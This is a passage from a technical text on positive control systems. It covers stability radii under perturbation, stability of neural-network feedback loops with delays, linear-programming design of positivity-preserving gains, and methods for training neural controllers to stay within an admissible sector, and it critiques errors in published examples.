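The closed-loop matrix has negative trace and determinant $k$, so for every $k > 0$ and every $a$ in the interval the loop is stable and $x$ converges exactly to $r$. But the matrix is not Metzler, because its off-diagonal entry $-1$ is negative. Reversing the sign of $\eta$ only moves the minus sign to the other off-diagonal entry. Removing the minus sign would not help either, because a Metzler matrix with a zero on its diagonal cannot be stable.

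As a result, the loop can overshoot its target. With $a = 2$ and $k = 10$, the eigenvalues are $-1 \pm 3i$, and a loop that starts at rest at zero overshoots by about 35%. A box certificate for the loop without the integrator does not rule out this overshoot.

Briat (2019), in *A biology-inspired approach to the positive integral control of positive systems*, looks for integral controllers whose output stays nonnegative, as it must when a controller can add a substance but not remove it. The simplest option is to switch the input off whenever the integrator asks for a negative value. For linear plants, classical frequency-domain tests such as the Popov criterion can then prove stability from any start, but chemical reactions inside a cell cannot readily implement the switch. The antithetic controller avoids it by using two nonnegative states:

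$$z_1' = r - k\eta_0 z_1z_2, \qquad z_2' = y - k\eta_0 z_1z_2, \qquad u = kz_1,$$

where $k$ and $\eta_0$ are positive constants. The product term cancels in the difference $z_1 - z_2$, which therefore integrates $r - y$. Another option, the exponential controller $u' = \alpha u(r - y)$, also keeps $u$ nonnegative, but if $u$ ever reaches zero it stays there.

The certificate does not apply to the antithetic loop, even though all of the loop's states stay nonnegative. Raising $z_2$ lowers $z_1'$, so a larger state no longer produces a larger rate of change, and the comparison with an upper linear system is not valid. Briat's stability results for the antithetic controller are mostly local and assume that the plant is stable without control. The plants in the running example do not meet that assumption, because their states grow unless the controller removes material.

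## Tolerance to larger perturbations and to time delays

With the trained network, the upper closed-loop matrix $M$ of the running example has row sums of only $-0.32$, so the loop is only narrowly stable. An engineer may therefore ask how far the plant's entries can move beyond their stated intervals before the loop becomes unstable. The model also omits delays, which occur because measurements and material take time to travel.

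### The stability radius of a positive system

The stability radius of a stable system is the size of the smallest perturbation of a stated form that makes it unstable. A common form is $M + D\Delta E$, with $D$ and $E$ known and $\Delta$ unknown. $D$ determines which states' equations change, $E$ determines which states the change depends on, and a matrix norm measures the size of $\Delta$. If $M$ is Metzler and Hurwitz and $D$ and $E$ are nonnegative, the radius is

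$$r = \frac{1}{\|E M^{-1} D\|}.$$

Hinrichsen and Plischke (2007), in *Robust stability and transient behaviour of positive linear systems*, credit this formula to Son and Hinrichsen. It holds for the usual norms, such as the largest absolute row sum and the largest singular value. Shafai, Chen and Kothandaraman (1997), in *Explicit formulas for stability radii of nonnegative and Metzlerian matrices*, also reduce the problem to one constant matrix. The largest singular value of this matrix gives the radius for unstructured perturbations, and a spectral radius gives it for structured ones.

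The proof for nonnegative $\Delta$ starts from a lemma in *Convex Optimization of the Basic Reproduction Number* (2021), which shows that adding a nonnegative matrix $F$ to $M$ preserves stability exactly when the spectral radius of $-FM^{-1}$ is below 1. For $F = D\Delta E$, this spectral radius equals that of $-\Delta E M^{-1}D$, which is at most $\|\Delta\|\,\|EM^{-1}D\|$. The loop is therefore stable if $\|\Delta\| < r$, and some nonnegative $\Delta$ with $\|\Delta\| = r$ destabilizes it.

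Perturbations with negative or complex entries need a different argument. For a general stable system, the radius for complex perturbations is

$$\frac{1}{\max_\omega \|G(i\omega)\|}, \qquad G(s) = E(sI - M)^{-1}D,$$

which requires a search over all frequencies $\omega$. Real perturbations lead to an even harder optimization, and their radius can be larger by any factor. In a positive system, $G(i\omega)$ is the integral of the nonnegative matrix $Ee^{Mt}D$ multiplied by an oscillating factor. Oscillation can only cause cancellation, so the maximum occurs at $\omega = 0$, where $G(0) = -EM^{-1}D$. Real and complex perturbations then have the same radius.

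In the running example, let $D$ be a column of ones, $E$ a row of ones and $\Delta$ a single number $\delta$, so that $\delta$ is added to every entry of $M$. Every row of $-M^{-1}$ sums to $1/0.32$, so $-EM^{-1}D = 3/0.32$ and

$$r = \frac{0.32}{3} \approx 0.107.$$

The row sums confirm this, since raising every entry by $\delta$ changes them to $-0.32 + 3\delta$. With the linear controller $u = -3y$, the row sums are $-2$ and the radius is 0.67.

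Errors in different entries are rarely equal. Hinrichsen and Plischke let each entry vary independently by at most $\delta p_{ij}$, where the engineer chooses a nonnegative matrix $P$ of relative error sizes. The system is stable for every such error exactly when $\delta$ is below

$$\frac{1}{\rho(-M^{-1}P)},$$

where $\rho$ is the spectral radius. If all $p_{ij}$ equal 1, the running example again has a radius of 0.107, because the worst case is for all entries to rise together. If only one entry is wrong, it can rise by at least 0.82, whichever entry it is.

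The same radius applies if the entries change over time or depend on the state, which is not true of general systems. Hinrichsen and Plischke prove the result for positive systems by showing that

$$|x(t)| \;\le\; e^{(M+\delta P)t}\,|x(0)|,$$

so one linear system bounds every perturbed one.

### The same formula for a neural loop

In *Robust Stability Analysis of Positive Lur'e System with Neural Network Feedback*, Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues apply the formula to a loop whose controller lies in a sector $[\Sigma_1, \Sigma_2]$. If the two conditions of the loop theorem hold, the radius is $1/\|EM^{-1}D\|$, where $M = A + B\Sigma_2C$. Only the upper gain of the sector affects the radius. This is because raising the entries of a Hurwitz Metzler matrix raises the entries of its negative inverse, as long as the matrix stays Hurwitz, so the largest closed-loop matrix has the smallest radius.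 For an interval plant, $A_{\text{high}}$ replaces $A$.

This radius is exact for the sector as a whole, because the linear controller $u = \Sigma_2y$ belongs to it. For a particular network it is a lower bound, and how far the true radius exceeds it depends on how tight the sector bound is. With one input and one output, suppose the network's gain reaches $\sigma_2$ at some output $y_0$. At the critical perturbation, $M + D\Delta E$ maps some nonnegative vector $z$ to zero. If $Cz > 0$, scaling $z$ so that $Cz = y_0$ gives a nonzero equilibrium of the neural loop. The loop then no longer converges to zero from every initial state, so the radius is exact for this network. With several inputs or outputs, a network may never reach all the entries of $\Sigma_2$ at once, so the radius can understate its tolerance even when the sector bound is tight.

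The published theorem also needs a further condition when $\Delta$ has negative entries. Its proof applies the positive loop theorem to the perturbed plant, but a negative perturbation can destroy the positivity on which that theorem depends. Take

$$x_1' = 2x_1 - 3\max(x_1, 0) + \delta x_2, \qquad x_2' = -x_2.$$

At $\delta = 0$, both states decay at rate 1 from any nonnegative initial state. The perturbation changes only the effect of $x_2$ on $x_1$, and the formula gives an infinite radius. But with $\delta = -0.1$ and initial state $(0, 1)$, $x_1$ becomes negative, the controller switches off, and $x_1$ diverges to minus infinity.

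One way to fill this gap is to check that $A + D\Delta E + B\Sigma_1C$ is still Metzler. In the running example, the smallest off-diagonal entry of the lower closed-loop matrix is 1, so all entries may fall by up to 1, although they may rise by only 0.107. The other way is to use a sector bound that also holds at negative outputs. A comparison of absolute values like that of Hinrichsen and Plischke then covers states of either sign.

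### Refining a sector bound by perturbing the plant

Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues also use the formula in reverse. They add larger and larger perturbations to a simulated neural loop until it becomes unstable at some $\Delta_c$. They then compute the constant gain at which the plant with this perturbation would lose stability,

$$g(\Delta_c) = \frac{1}{\|C(A + D\Delta_cE)^{-1}B\|},$$

and propose it as a tighter upper sector bound for the network. The norm discards the sign of the gain, which is negative when the perturbed plant needs feedback to be stable, as in the running example. The sign therefore has to be restored first.

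Even with the correct sign, this number is only a lower limit on valid upper bounds, so it is not safe to use as an upper bound itself. Suppose $\sigma$ is a valid upper bound for the network and the perturbed loop is still positive. If $\sigma$ were below $g(\Delta_c)$, the loop would be stable at $\Delta_c$. The loop was unstable there in simulation, so $\sigma$ must be at least $g(\Delta_c)$.

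For one input and one output, the two would be equal if the search found the exact perturbation at which convergence first fails from any start in the range. A finite set of simulations usually finds a larger perturbation, so the resulting gain is too low. The range of starts also matters. For example, when the two-neuron network $-2\tanh(x) - \tanh(0.5x)$ controls the plant $x' = (1.5 + \delta)x + u$ from starts up to 0.8, the loop first fails at $\delta \approx 0.635$, which gives a gain of $-2.135$. At $x = 1$ the network's gain is only $-1.985$. Applying the refined bound up to $x = 1$ would therefore certify the plant $x' = 2.05x + u$, although its state grows when it starts at $x = 1$.

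The network-controlled loop in the paper becomes unstable at a perturbation of 3.15, which the authors use to compute a refined bound of 0.25, but their own plot shows the network's output lying outside that bound. The experiment can reveal how loose an existing bound is, but a certificate needs a proven bound, such as one from the layer-by-layer recursion.

### Errors in the published examples

Neither of the paper's two examples meets the theorem's conditions as printed. The first has

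$$A = \begin{bmatrix} -5 & 5 & 1 \\ 6 & -7 & 1 \\ 2 & 1 & -5 \end{bmatrix},$$

with $B$ a column of ones, $C$ a row of ones and the sector $[-2, -0.48]$. Subtracting 2 from every entry leaves three off-diagonal entries equal to $-1$, so the lower matrix is not Metzler. The upper matrix is Hurwitz, but with the printed $D = (1, 0.5, 1)^\top$ and $E = (0.5, 1, 1)$ the formula gives a radius of 0.65 instead of the reported 0.26.

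The controller $f(y) = -1.5y + 0.01y^3 + \sin(2y)$ does not fit its sector either, because $f(y)/y$ tends to $0.5$ as $y$ goes to zero. With a gain of 0.5 the plant is unstable, so small states grow even without perturbation. The reported simulations, which converge up to a perturbation of 0.26, must have used a different plant or function.

The second example has a trained network with the sector $[-0.91, 0.91]$ and

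$$A = \begin{bmatrix} -5 & 3 & 1 \\ 2 & -5 & 1 \\ 3 & 1 & -4 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 \\ 1 \\ 0.4 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{bmatrix} 0.3 & 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The rows of $A + 0.91BC$ sum to about 0.05, 0.09 and 0.84. A Metzler matrix whose row sums are all positive is unstable, so the theorem does not apply. The plant is stable only for constant gains below about 0.71.

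For the perturbation in this example, which changes only the top-left entry, the formula still returns a radius of about 1.01, whereas the paper reports 2.04. The norm makes the result positive even when $M$ is already unstable, so an engineer must check that $M$ is Hurwitz first. These errors are probably misprints. They do not affect the theory, but the examples provide no evidence for it.

### Conditions for stability under any delay

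The running example originally has a delay $\tau$, which the earlier calculations set to zero. Montazeri and Siami write the loop as

$$x'(t) = A_0x(t) + A_1x(t-\tau) + B\Phi(Cx(t-\tau)).$$

The matrix $A_0$ acts immediately, while $A_1$ and the controller act on the state as it was $\tau$ seconds ago. The endpoints of $A_0$ are

$$\begin{bmatrix} -8 & 2 & 1 \\ 3 & -10 & 2 \\ 1 & 2 & -8 \end{bmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{bmatrix} -7.5 & 2.5 & 1.5 \\ 3.5 & -9.5 & 2.5 \\ 1.5 & 2.5 & -7.5 \end{bmatrix},$$

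and every entry of $A_1$ lies between 3 and 3.5. The starting state is no longer a single vector but a history, the values of $x$ over the $\tau$ seconds before time zero.

Their theorem guarantees stability from nonnegative histories for every constant delay, with $B$ and $C$ nonnegative, if

- the lower endpoint of $A_0$ is Metzler,
- the lower endpoint of $A_1$ plus $B\Sigma_1C$ has no negative entry, and
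- $H = A_{0,\text{high}} + A_{1,\text{high}} + B\Sigma_2C$ is Hurwitz.

Unlike the Metzler condition, the second condition also applies to the diagonal entries. This is because $x_i(t-\tau)$ may still be positive when $x_i(t)$ reaches zero, and a negative coefficient on $x_i(t-\tau)$ would then push $x_i$ below zero.

Positivity follows by induction over time intervals of length $\tau$. During the first $\tau$ seconds, the delayed terms depend only on the known history and are at least $(A_{1,\text{low}} + B\Sigma_1C)x(t-\tau)$, which is nonnegative. The loop is therefore a positive linear system with a nonnegative input, so its states stay nonnegative. The same argument then applies to the next $\tau$ seconds, and so on.

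### A Lyapunov function with an integral

The weighted sum $V = v^\top x$ alone may rise for a while, because a large past state can still be about to arrive. The remedy is to count what is on its way as well. Let $N = A_{1,\text{high}} + B\Sigma_2C$, which is nonnegative, and choose $v > 0$ and $\varepsilon > 0$ with $v^\top H \le -\varepsilon v^\top$. Define

$$W(t) = v^\top x(t) + \int_{t-\tau}^{t} v^\top N x(s)\,ds.$$

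Since $A_{0,\text{high}} = H - N$, the sum $V$ satisfies

$$V'(t) \;\le\; v^\top Hx(t) - v^\top Nx(t) + v^\top Nx(t-\tau).$$

The derivative of the integral is $v^\top Nx(t) - v^\top Nx(t-\tau)$, which cancels the last two terms. What remains is

$$W'(t) \;\le\; v^\top Hx(t) \;\le\; -\varepsilon V(t).$$

So $W$ never increases, all states stay bounded, and the integral of $V$ over all time is finite. Bounded states limit how fast $V$ can change, so with a finite integral, $V$ must go to zero. The conditions on $v$ do not depend on the delay.

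In the running example, $H$ is the same matrix as the delay-free $M$, so the earlier weights $v = (11, 9, 10)$ still work. Every entry of $N$ is $3.5 - 2.44 = 1.06$, and

$$W = 11x_1 + 9x_2 + 10x_3 + 31.8\int_{t-\tau}^{t} y(s)\,ds.$$

The network's sector bound holds only for outputs up to 4.5, so we also need to know which histories keep the output in that range. Montazeri and Siami call the combined case with delay and interval uncertainty globally stable, but a local bound cannot support that claim. $W$ is poorly suited to finding safe histories because its initial value grows with the delay. The earlier box, with every state between 0 and 1.5, works better. If the whole history lies in this box, a state that reaches 1.5 has a derivative of at most $1.5 \cdot (-0.32)$, whatever the delay, so no state leaves the box.

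### No margin in the positivity condition

In the running example, the lower endpoint of $A_1$ has entries of 3 and the network's lower gain is $-3$, so every entry of $A_{1,\text{low}} + B\Sigma_1C$ is zero. A lower gain of $-3.01$, or a sensor that reads 1% high, would make these entries negative and violate the condition for the system with delays. Without delays, the gain could go down to $-4$ before any off-diagonal entry became negative.

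Losing positivity here need not mean losing stability. Suppose the sector bound also holds at negative outputs, as it does for an odd network. Taking absolute values gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}|x(t)| \;\le\; A_{0,\text{high}}|x(t)| + N|x(t-\tau)|$$

as long as no delayed coefficient is below $-1.06$. The loop is then stable even if the lower gain drops to $-4.06$, although some states may become negative.

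This argument also covers the simulated histories of mixed sign, which the published theorem does not. For the case with delay but no interval uncertainty, Montazeri and Siami drew 100 constant histories for each of four delays, from 0.2 to 16 seconds, and most of these histories have at least one negative entry. In another test, they drew five plants from the interval, with delays between 0.2 and 3 seconds, and ran each from ten nonnegative starts, which the theorem does cover.

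### How fast a delayed loop decays

Montazeri and Siami then derive a decay rate of $\varepsilon/(1 + \beta\tau)$, where $\beta$ is the largest ratio $(v^\top N)_j/v_j$. To prove this, they bound $W$ at times when $V(t)$ equals its largest value over the preceding $\tau$ seconds, and they assert that such times are dense. But no such times exist if $V$ falls steadily.

The rate itself can also be wrong. For $x'(t) = -2x(t) + x(t-1)$, we have $\beta = 1$ and can take $\varepsilon$ as close to 1 as we like, so the formula promises a rate of nearly 0.5. The true rate is about 0.443. It comes from an equation that Nguyen and Pham, in *Robust Stability of Positive Linear Time-Delay Systems under Affine Parameter Perturbations*, prove for linear positive systems. If $\mu$ is the largest real part among the roots of the delayed system's characteristic equation, then $\mu$ is also the dominant eigenvalue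 of

$$A_0 + e^{-\tau\mu}A_1.$$

In the example, the equation becomes $\mu = -2 + e^{-\mu}$, which gives $\mu \approx -0.443$. Delay cannot destabilize such a system because a zero or positive $\mu$ would contradict the equation. The factor $e^{-\tau\mu}$ would then be at most 1, so $\mu$ would be at most the dominant eigenvalue of $A_0 + A_1$, which is negative.

A correct exponential bound for the neural loop uses the same factor. Suppose $w > 0$ and $r > 0$ satisfy

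$$(A_{0,\text{high}} + e^{r\tau}N)\,w \;\le\; -r\,w.$$

Then $kwe^{-rt}$ falls no faster than the loop's upper bound allows, so a trajectory whose history lies below this curve stays below it, provided the outputs stay in the sector's range. When $H$ is Hurwitz, such an $r$ exists for every delay, so the decay is exponential.

The certified rate can be very low, however. In the running example with $w = (1,1,1)$, the condition becomes $3.18e^{r\tau} \le 3.5 - r$. The certified rate is 0.32 per second without delay, 0.042 with a delay of 2 seconds and 0.0059 with a delay of 16 seconds. At 0.0059 per second, a deviation takes about two minutes to halve. The simulations with a 16-second delay used the lower endpoints of $A_0$ and $A_1$, for which the same calculation gives 0.067 per second, so they do not show how slowly deviations can decay in the worst plant.

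Nguyen and Pham also extend the stability radius to linear positive systems with delays. When $A_0$ and $A_1$ have perturbations with the same $D$ and $E$, the two sizes simply add up, and the limit on their sum is

$$\frac{1}{\|E(A_0 + A_1)^{-1}D\|},$$

whatever the delay. In the running example, if every entry of $A_0$ rises by $\delta_0$ and every entry of $A_1$ by $\delta_1$, the loop stays stable for every delay as long as $\delta_0 + \delta_1 < 0.107$. *Robustness of Exponential Stability of a Class of Switched Linear Systems* (2022) gives lower bounds on the radius for systems that switch among several positive systems with delays.

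### The controller's delay must match the plant's

The conditions imply that $A_{0,\text{high}}$ is Hurwitz, because $N$ is nonnegative and $A_{0,\text{high}} = H - N$. The undelayed part of the plant must therefore be stable without control. A delayed controller can only offset growth that arrives with the same delay. In the running example, all the growth comes from $A_1$, and the controller subtracts from it before it reaches the states.

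The certificate is lost if the plant acts immediately and only the controller is delayed, as when measurements travel over a slow network. At the upper endpoint with $u = -3y$ and equal states, each state then obeys

$$x_i'(t) = 7x_i(t) - 9x_i(t-\tau),$$

which is unstable once the delay exceeds about 0.12 seconds. No constant gain stabilizes this plant once the delay reaches $1/7$ of a second.

A small mismatch between two long delays can be enough. Suppose $A_1$ acts after 2 seconds and the controller after 2.2. For equal states at the upper endpoint with $u = -3y$,

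$$x_i'(t) = -3.5x_i(t) + 10.5x_i(t-2) - 9x_i(t-2.2).$$

This equation has a solution that oscillates about once per second and grows at a rate of about 0.2. If the controller acts after 2.1 seconds instead, equal states still decay, but the certificate no longer applies because the controller's negative term is now the only term with that delay.

There is also no suitable gain when only the plant has a delay. Positivity would then require a gain of at least $-1$, because the smallest off-diagonal entry of $A_{0,\text{low}}$ is 1, while decay still requires a gain below $-7/3$. "Every delay" in the theorem therefore means every delay common to the plant and the controller, and an engineer has to establish that the two delays are equal before relying on the theorem.

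## Designing and training controllers that keep the loop positive

The certificates so far apply to a finished controller. An engineer can also design a controller to meet the same two conditions, a Metzler lower matrix and a Hurwitz upper matrix. For a linear controller that measures every state, the design problem is a linear program. The conditions also give the sector that a neural network must stay in during training.

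### Finding a gain with a linear program

Let the plant be $x' = Ax + Bu$ and the controller $u = Kx$, with $K$ unknown. The row test needs a vector $w > 0$ with $(A + BK)w < 0$, and this inequality multiplies the unknown $K$ by the unknown $w$. The substitution $Z = K\operatorname{diag}(w)$, which multiplies column $j$ of $K$ by $w_j$, removes the product. Since $Kw = Z\mathbf{1}$, the conditions become

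$$Aw + BZ\mathbf{1} < 0, \qquad a_{ij}w_j + (BZ)_{ij} \ge 0 \ \text{ for } i \ne j, \qquad w > 0.$$

The second condition is the Metzler condition with column $j$ multiplied by $w_j$, which does not change any sign. The conditions are linear in $w$ and $Z$, and any solution gives the gain $K = Z\operatorname{diag}(w)^{-1}$. Conversely, every gain that makes the loop positive and stable has a $w$ from the row test and so gives a solution, so if the program has no solution, no such gain exists.

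Ait Rami and Tadeo (2007), in *Controller Synthesis for Positive Linear Systems With Bounded Controls*, solved the design problem by linear programming, including cases with nonnegative controllers, unequal upper and lower input limits, and uncertain plants. Hmamed, Benzaouia and colleagues (2008), in *Memoryless Control to Drive States of Delayed Continuous-time Systems*, added a delayed term $A_1x(t-r)$ with $A_1 \ge 0$. This term enters the stability inequality as $(A + A_1)w$ and leaves the sign constraints unchanged.

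The plant itself need not be positive. One of Hmamed and colleagues' examples has

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & -0.5 \\ -0.3 & -0.7 \end{bmatrix}, \quad A_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 0.1 & 0.2 \\ 0.3 & 0.1 \end{bmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{bmatrix} -0.4 \\ -0.2 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Their gain, $K = (-1.55,\ -1.33)$, raises both off-diagonal entries of $A$ to just above zero. It also raises the diagonal entries, which slows the loop. With the delay set to zero, the uncontrolled plant decays at a rate of 0.6 and the controlled one at 0.04. The fastest decay rate any positivity-preserving gain can reach here is about 0.08, at $K = (-1.5,\ -1.25)$.

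The vector $w$ also defines a safe box, $0 \le x \le w$, so the program can handle actuator limits. If $K \ge 0$ and $Kw \le \bar u$, the input stays between 0 and $\bar u$ from every start in the box. Hmamed and colleagues illustrate this with the sign of $B$ reversed and $\bar u = 10$, but their printed gain, $(0.0127,\ 0.7884)$, leaves both off-diagonal entries of the closed-loop matrix negative. The gain $(1.5,\ 1.25)$ works, with a box in which each state can start as high as 3.6.

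Briat adds a disturbance and minimizes the $L_\infty$ gain in the same program. He also shows that an engineer can fix some entries of $K$ at zero, or bound each entry from above and below, without making the conditions conservative. A bound $k^- \le K_{ij} \le k^+$ becomes $k^-w_j \le Z_{ij} \le k^+w_j$. For general linear systems, design with such restrictions is NP-hard. Zero entries matter in large networks, where each actuator receives only local measurements, so Rantzer computes distributed controllers by linear programming.

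### Gains for an interval plant

For an interval plant with known $B$, the lower endpoint goes into the sign constraints and the upper endpoint into the stability constraint:

$$A_{\text{high}}w + BZ\mathbf{1} < 0, \qquad (A_{\text{low}})_{ij}w_j + (BZ)_{ij} \ge 0 \ \text{ for } i \ne j.$$

By the one-endpoint theorem, this program finds a gain whenever one exists that makes every loop in the interval positive and stable.

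If $B$ has intervals too, the stability constraint takes the form found earlier for uncertain actuators: $BZ\mathbf{1}$ becomes $B_{\text{high}}p - B_{\text{low}}q$, where $Z\mathbf{1} = p - q$ and $p, q \ge 0$. In the sign constraints, $BZ$ becomes $B_{\text{low}}Z^+ - B_{\text{high}}Z^-$, where $Z = Z^+ - Z^-$ and both parts are nonnegative. The two splits must be separate because positive and negative entries in a row of $Z$ can partly cancel in $Z\mathbf{1}$. The program still finds a gain whenever a suitable one exists, since all the loops share one $w$.

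Hmamed and colleagues instead allow any weighted average of a finite list of plants. They look for one $K$ and one $w$ that satisfy the inequalities for every plant on the list. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because stable Metzler matrices that are not ordered may have no common $w$.

In the running example, suppose the controller could measure the three states separately instead of only their sum. The single input acts equally on all three, so $k_j$ is added to every entry of column $j$. The smallest off-diagonal entries in the columns of $A_{\text{low}}$ are 4, 5 and 4, so the lowest admissible gains are $K = (-4, -5, -4)$. The upper endpoint then becomes

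$$\begin{bmatrix} -8 & 1 & 1 \\ 3 & -11 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 & -8 \end{bmatrix},$$

whose rows all sum to $-6$. With only the total $y$, the lowest admissible gain is $-4$ on every state, and the row sums are $-5$. Two more sensors therefore raise the best guaranteed decay rate from 5 to 6.

### When the controller does not measure every state

The substitution fails for output feedback, $u = KCx$, because $Z$ must equal $KC\operatorname{diag}(w)$ for some $K$, and this constraint depends on $w$. The product $KCw$ again multiplies the unknowns $K$ and $w$.

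Without the positivity requirement, deciding whether some $K$ makes $A + BKC$ Hurwitz is NP-hard, even for one known plant. Control theorists had asked for decades whether a fast algorithm exists for this problem, until two papers in September 2026 proved it NP-hard. *Static output-feedback stabilization is NP-hard* (Löfberg, 2026) proves it for plants with a single input, and *Complexity of Output Feedback Stabilization* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2026) proves it for plants with a single output.

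Both of these cases become linear programs when we also require the loop to be positive. Take a single output $y = cx$ with $c \ge 0$ and $c \neq 0$. Since $w$ is positive, so is $cw$, and we can scale $w$ so that $cw = 1$. Then $(A + BKc)w = Aw + BK$, which is linear in $w$ and $K$. The sign constraints on $A + BKc$ are also linear. For a single input with $B \ge 0$, we use the column test and scale $v$ so that $v^\top B = 1$, and the test becomes $v^\top A + KC < 0$.

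*Static output feedback control for positive systems via LP approach* (Meng, Zhu and Zhang, 2012) uses a singular value decomposition to derive exact linear programs for single-output plants. *Solvability of static output-feedback stabilization for LTI positive systems* (Ait Rami, 2011) solves the case of one input and one output, and extends the method to several inputs when the gain matrix has rank one. A rank-one gain combines all the outputs into one signal, so for a fixed combination the plant effectively has a single output.

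The direct formulation is not linear when there are several inputs and outputs and no limit on rank. *Static Output Feedback Synthesis for MIMO LTI Constrained Positive Systems* writes $KC$ as a sum of rank-one matrices to obtain linear programming conditions. Roszak and Davison (2009), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for stabilizability of positive LTI systems*, instead use a vertex-based algorithm that also covers output feedback.

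### Two demands on the same gain

Negative feedback stabilizes the running example by lowering every entry of the matrix, including the off-diagonal entries, which must not fall below zero. With $u = \sigma y$, the limits found earlier are $\sigma \ge -4$ for positivity and $\sigma < -7/3$ for stability.

A wider interval brings these limits closer together. Keep the center of the interval fixed and let every entry have an interval of width $\delta$. The smallest off-diagonal entry of the lower endpoint is then $4.5 - \delta/2$, and the row sums of the upper endpoint are $5.5 + 3\delta/2$. The admissible gains satisfy

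$$-\left(4.5 - \frac{\delta}{2}\right) \;\le\; \sigma \;<\; -\frac{5.5 + 1.5\delta}{3}.$$

This range has length $8/3 - \delta$, so no gain is left once each entry's interval is $8/3$ wide. With three separate sensors, the limit is 3.

A neural network $\Phi$ that measures only $y$ must keep $\Phi(y)/y$ within the same limits. The earlier argument with three equal states gives the upper limit. For the lower limit, if $\Phi(y)/y$ is too small at some output, the state with all of $y$ in one compartment drives another state negative for some plant in the interval. The same value of $y$ can come from either kind of state, so even a nonlinear controller must meet both limits at every output.

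### Plants that no such controller can stabilize

If $B \ge 0$, a nonnegative gain can only raise the entries of $A$. Miller, Dai and colleagues (2023) point out in *Data-Driven Control of Positive Linear Systems using Linear Programming* that such a gain therefore cannot stabilize an unstable positive plant.

If some states have no actuator acting on them directly, the block of $A$ for those states must also be Hurwitz already, or no feedback can make the loop both positive and stable. Feedback does not change the rows of those states, so the closed-loop matrix contains the same block. If a Metzler matrix is Hurwitz, so is every block formed by keeping the same set of rows and columns. This follows from the row test, because dropping the other columns removes only nonnegative terms from each remaining row's weighted sum.

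For example, no controller can stabilize the plant $x_1' = x_1 + x_2$, $x_2' = u$ while keeping both states nonnegative, because a positive $x_1$ grows unless $x_2$ is negative. Without the nonnegativity requirement, the linear feedback $u = -6x_1 - 4x_2$ stabilizes the plant, giving eigenvalues $-1$ and $-2$.

For a single input with $B \ge 0$ and full state measurement, one can determine whether a suitable controller exists without a linear program. The sign constraints in column $j$ set a lower limit on each gain $k_j$. Setting every gain to its limit gives the smallest admissible closed-loop matrix, and a suitable controller exists exactly when that matrix is Hurwitz. If the input acts on no state other than $x_j$, then $k_j$ has no lower limit, and one checks sufficiently negative values instead. With several inputs there may be no smallest matrix, so the linear program is necessary.

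These limits can also apply to controllers with an internal state. Many controllers use an observer, which updates an estimate $\hat x$ of the state from the measured outputs, and then apply $u = K\hat x$. *Positive Observers and Dynamic Output-Feedback Controllers for Interval Positive Linear Systems* (Shu, Lam and colleagues, 2008) proves that no such controller stabilizes an unstable positive plant if $x$ and $\hat x$ must stay nonnegative from every nonnegative start. The plant's matrix $A$ is a block of the combined matrix, so by the block argument $A$ would have to be Hurwitz.

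Shu and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring that the error $x - \hat x$ also be nonnegative. With $K \le 0$, the controller then never removes more than it would with the true state. Setting the initial estimate to zero meets the requirement at the start. Their design covers interval plants but only gains without positive entries, and they leave gains of mixed sign as an open problem.

This distinction may also explain why two discrete-time results seem to conflict. Ait Rami and Tadeo (2006), in *Positive observation problem for linear discrete positive systems*, conclude that positive observers cannot stabilize an unstable positive system. *Positive Observers Revisited* (2026) proves that feedback from positive observers can stabilize positive systems. It also covers more plants than earlier designs and gives conditions for convergence in expectation under random noise. The two results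 are compatible if the 2026 paper's conditions restrict the starting estimates.

### Training a network inside the admissible sector

The neural controllers in the earlier examples learned to imitate a conventional controller and were tested for stability only after training. The training did not favor networks that would pass. If a network fails, the engineer can retrain it or certify it for a smaller range of outputs, as Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues do with a local bound.

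For a fixed $w$, the conditions on the sector are linear inequalities. $\Sigma_1$ must satisfy the sign constraints with $A_{\text{low}}$, and $\Sigma_2$ must satisfy $A_{\text{high}}w + B\Sigma_2Cw < 0$. In the running example, these inequalities allow any sector from $-4$ up to a value below $-7/3$, such as $[-4, -2.4]$. Several methods can keep a network inside the chosen sector.

**Penalties.** The training loss can include a term that grows when the computed bounds $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ leave the admissible range, such as

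$$\mu\max(0,\ -4-\sigma_1) + \mu\max(0,\ \sigma_2+2.4), \qquad \mu > 0.$$

Gradient descent can reduce this term because the bounds are formulas in the weights. Montazeri Hedesh and Siami report that their global bound takes about 25 microseconds to compute, so a training loop can recompute it at every step. But a penalty discourages violations without preventing them, so the network may leave the sector during training, and the final weights still need a check. Penalizing violations only at sampled outputs is weaker, since it does not penalize violations between the samples.

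**Projection of the output.** A final layer can force the control signal into the sector, whatever the network $N$ before it computes:

$$u = \min\bigl(\max(N(y),\ -4y),\ -2.4y\bigr).$$

The sector bound then holds for every nonnegative output and every choice of weights, with or without biases. Since the loop theorem covers controllers that change over time, the loop stays positive and stable while the network learns on the real plant. However, the gradient with respect to the weights vanishes wherever the final layer overrides the network, which can stall training there.

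**A network that sets the gain.** Let the network $g$ choose the gain instead of the control signal:

$$u = \bigl(-4 + 1.6\,s(g(y))\bigr)\,y,$$

where $s$ is the logistic function, which increases smoothly from 0 to 1. The gain always lies between $-4$ and $-2.4$, and the gradient with respect to the gain is never exactly zero. With several inputs and outputs, the network sets each entry of the gain matrix separately. This design has a further advantage: the controller has the form $\Sigma(y)y$ by construction, so if the gain stays in its range at negative outputs too, the certificate covers starting states of any sign.

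**Constraints on the weights.** An engineer can also split the controller into a fixed linear part and a bias-free network:

$$u = -3.2y + N(y).$$

If the product of absolute weights $\Gamma$ from the global bound is at most 0.8, the sector is again $[-4, -2.4]$. After each training step, the program checks $\Gamma$ and shrinks the output weights if $\Gamma$ exceeds 0.8. The global bound is enough here, even though the plant is unstable, because the fixed gain of $-3.2$ stabilizes the plant and the network only adjusts that gain.

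Sign constraints on the network's weights allow a larger $\Gamma$. If the hidden weights are nonnegative, the output weights are nonpositive and the activation is increasing, then $N(y)$ lies between $-\Gamma y$ and 0. The controller $u = -2.4y + N(y)$ can then have a $\Gamma$ of up to 1.6. However, the constraints limit $N$ to monotone functions, so its output can never rise when a measured output rises.

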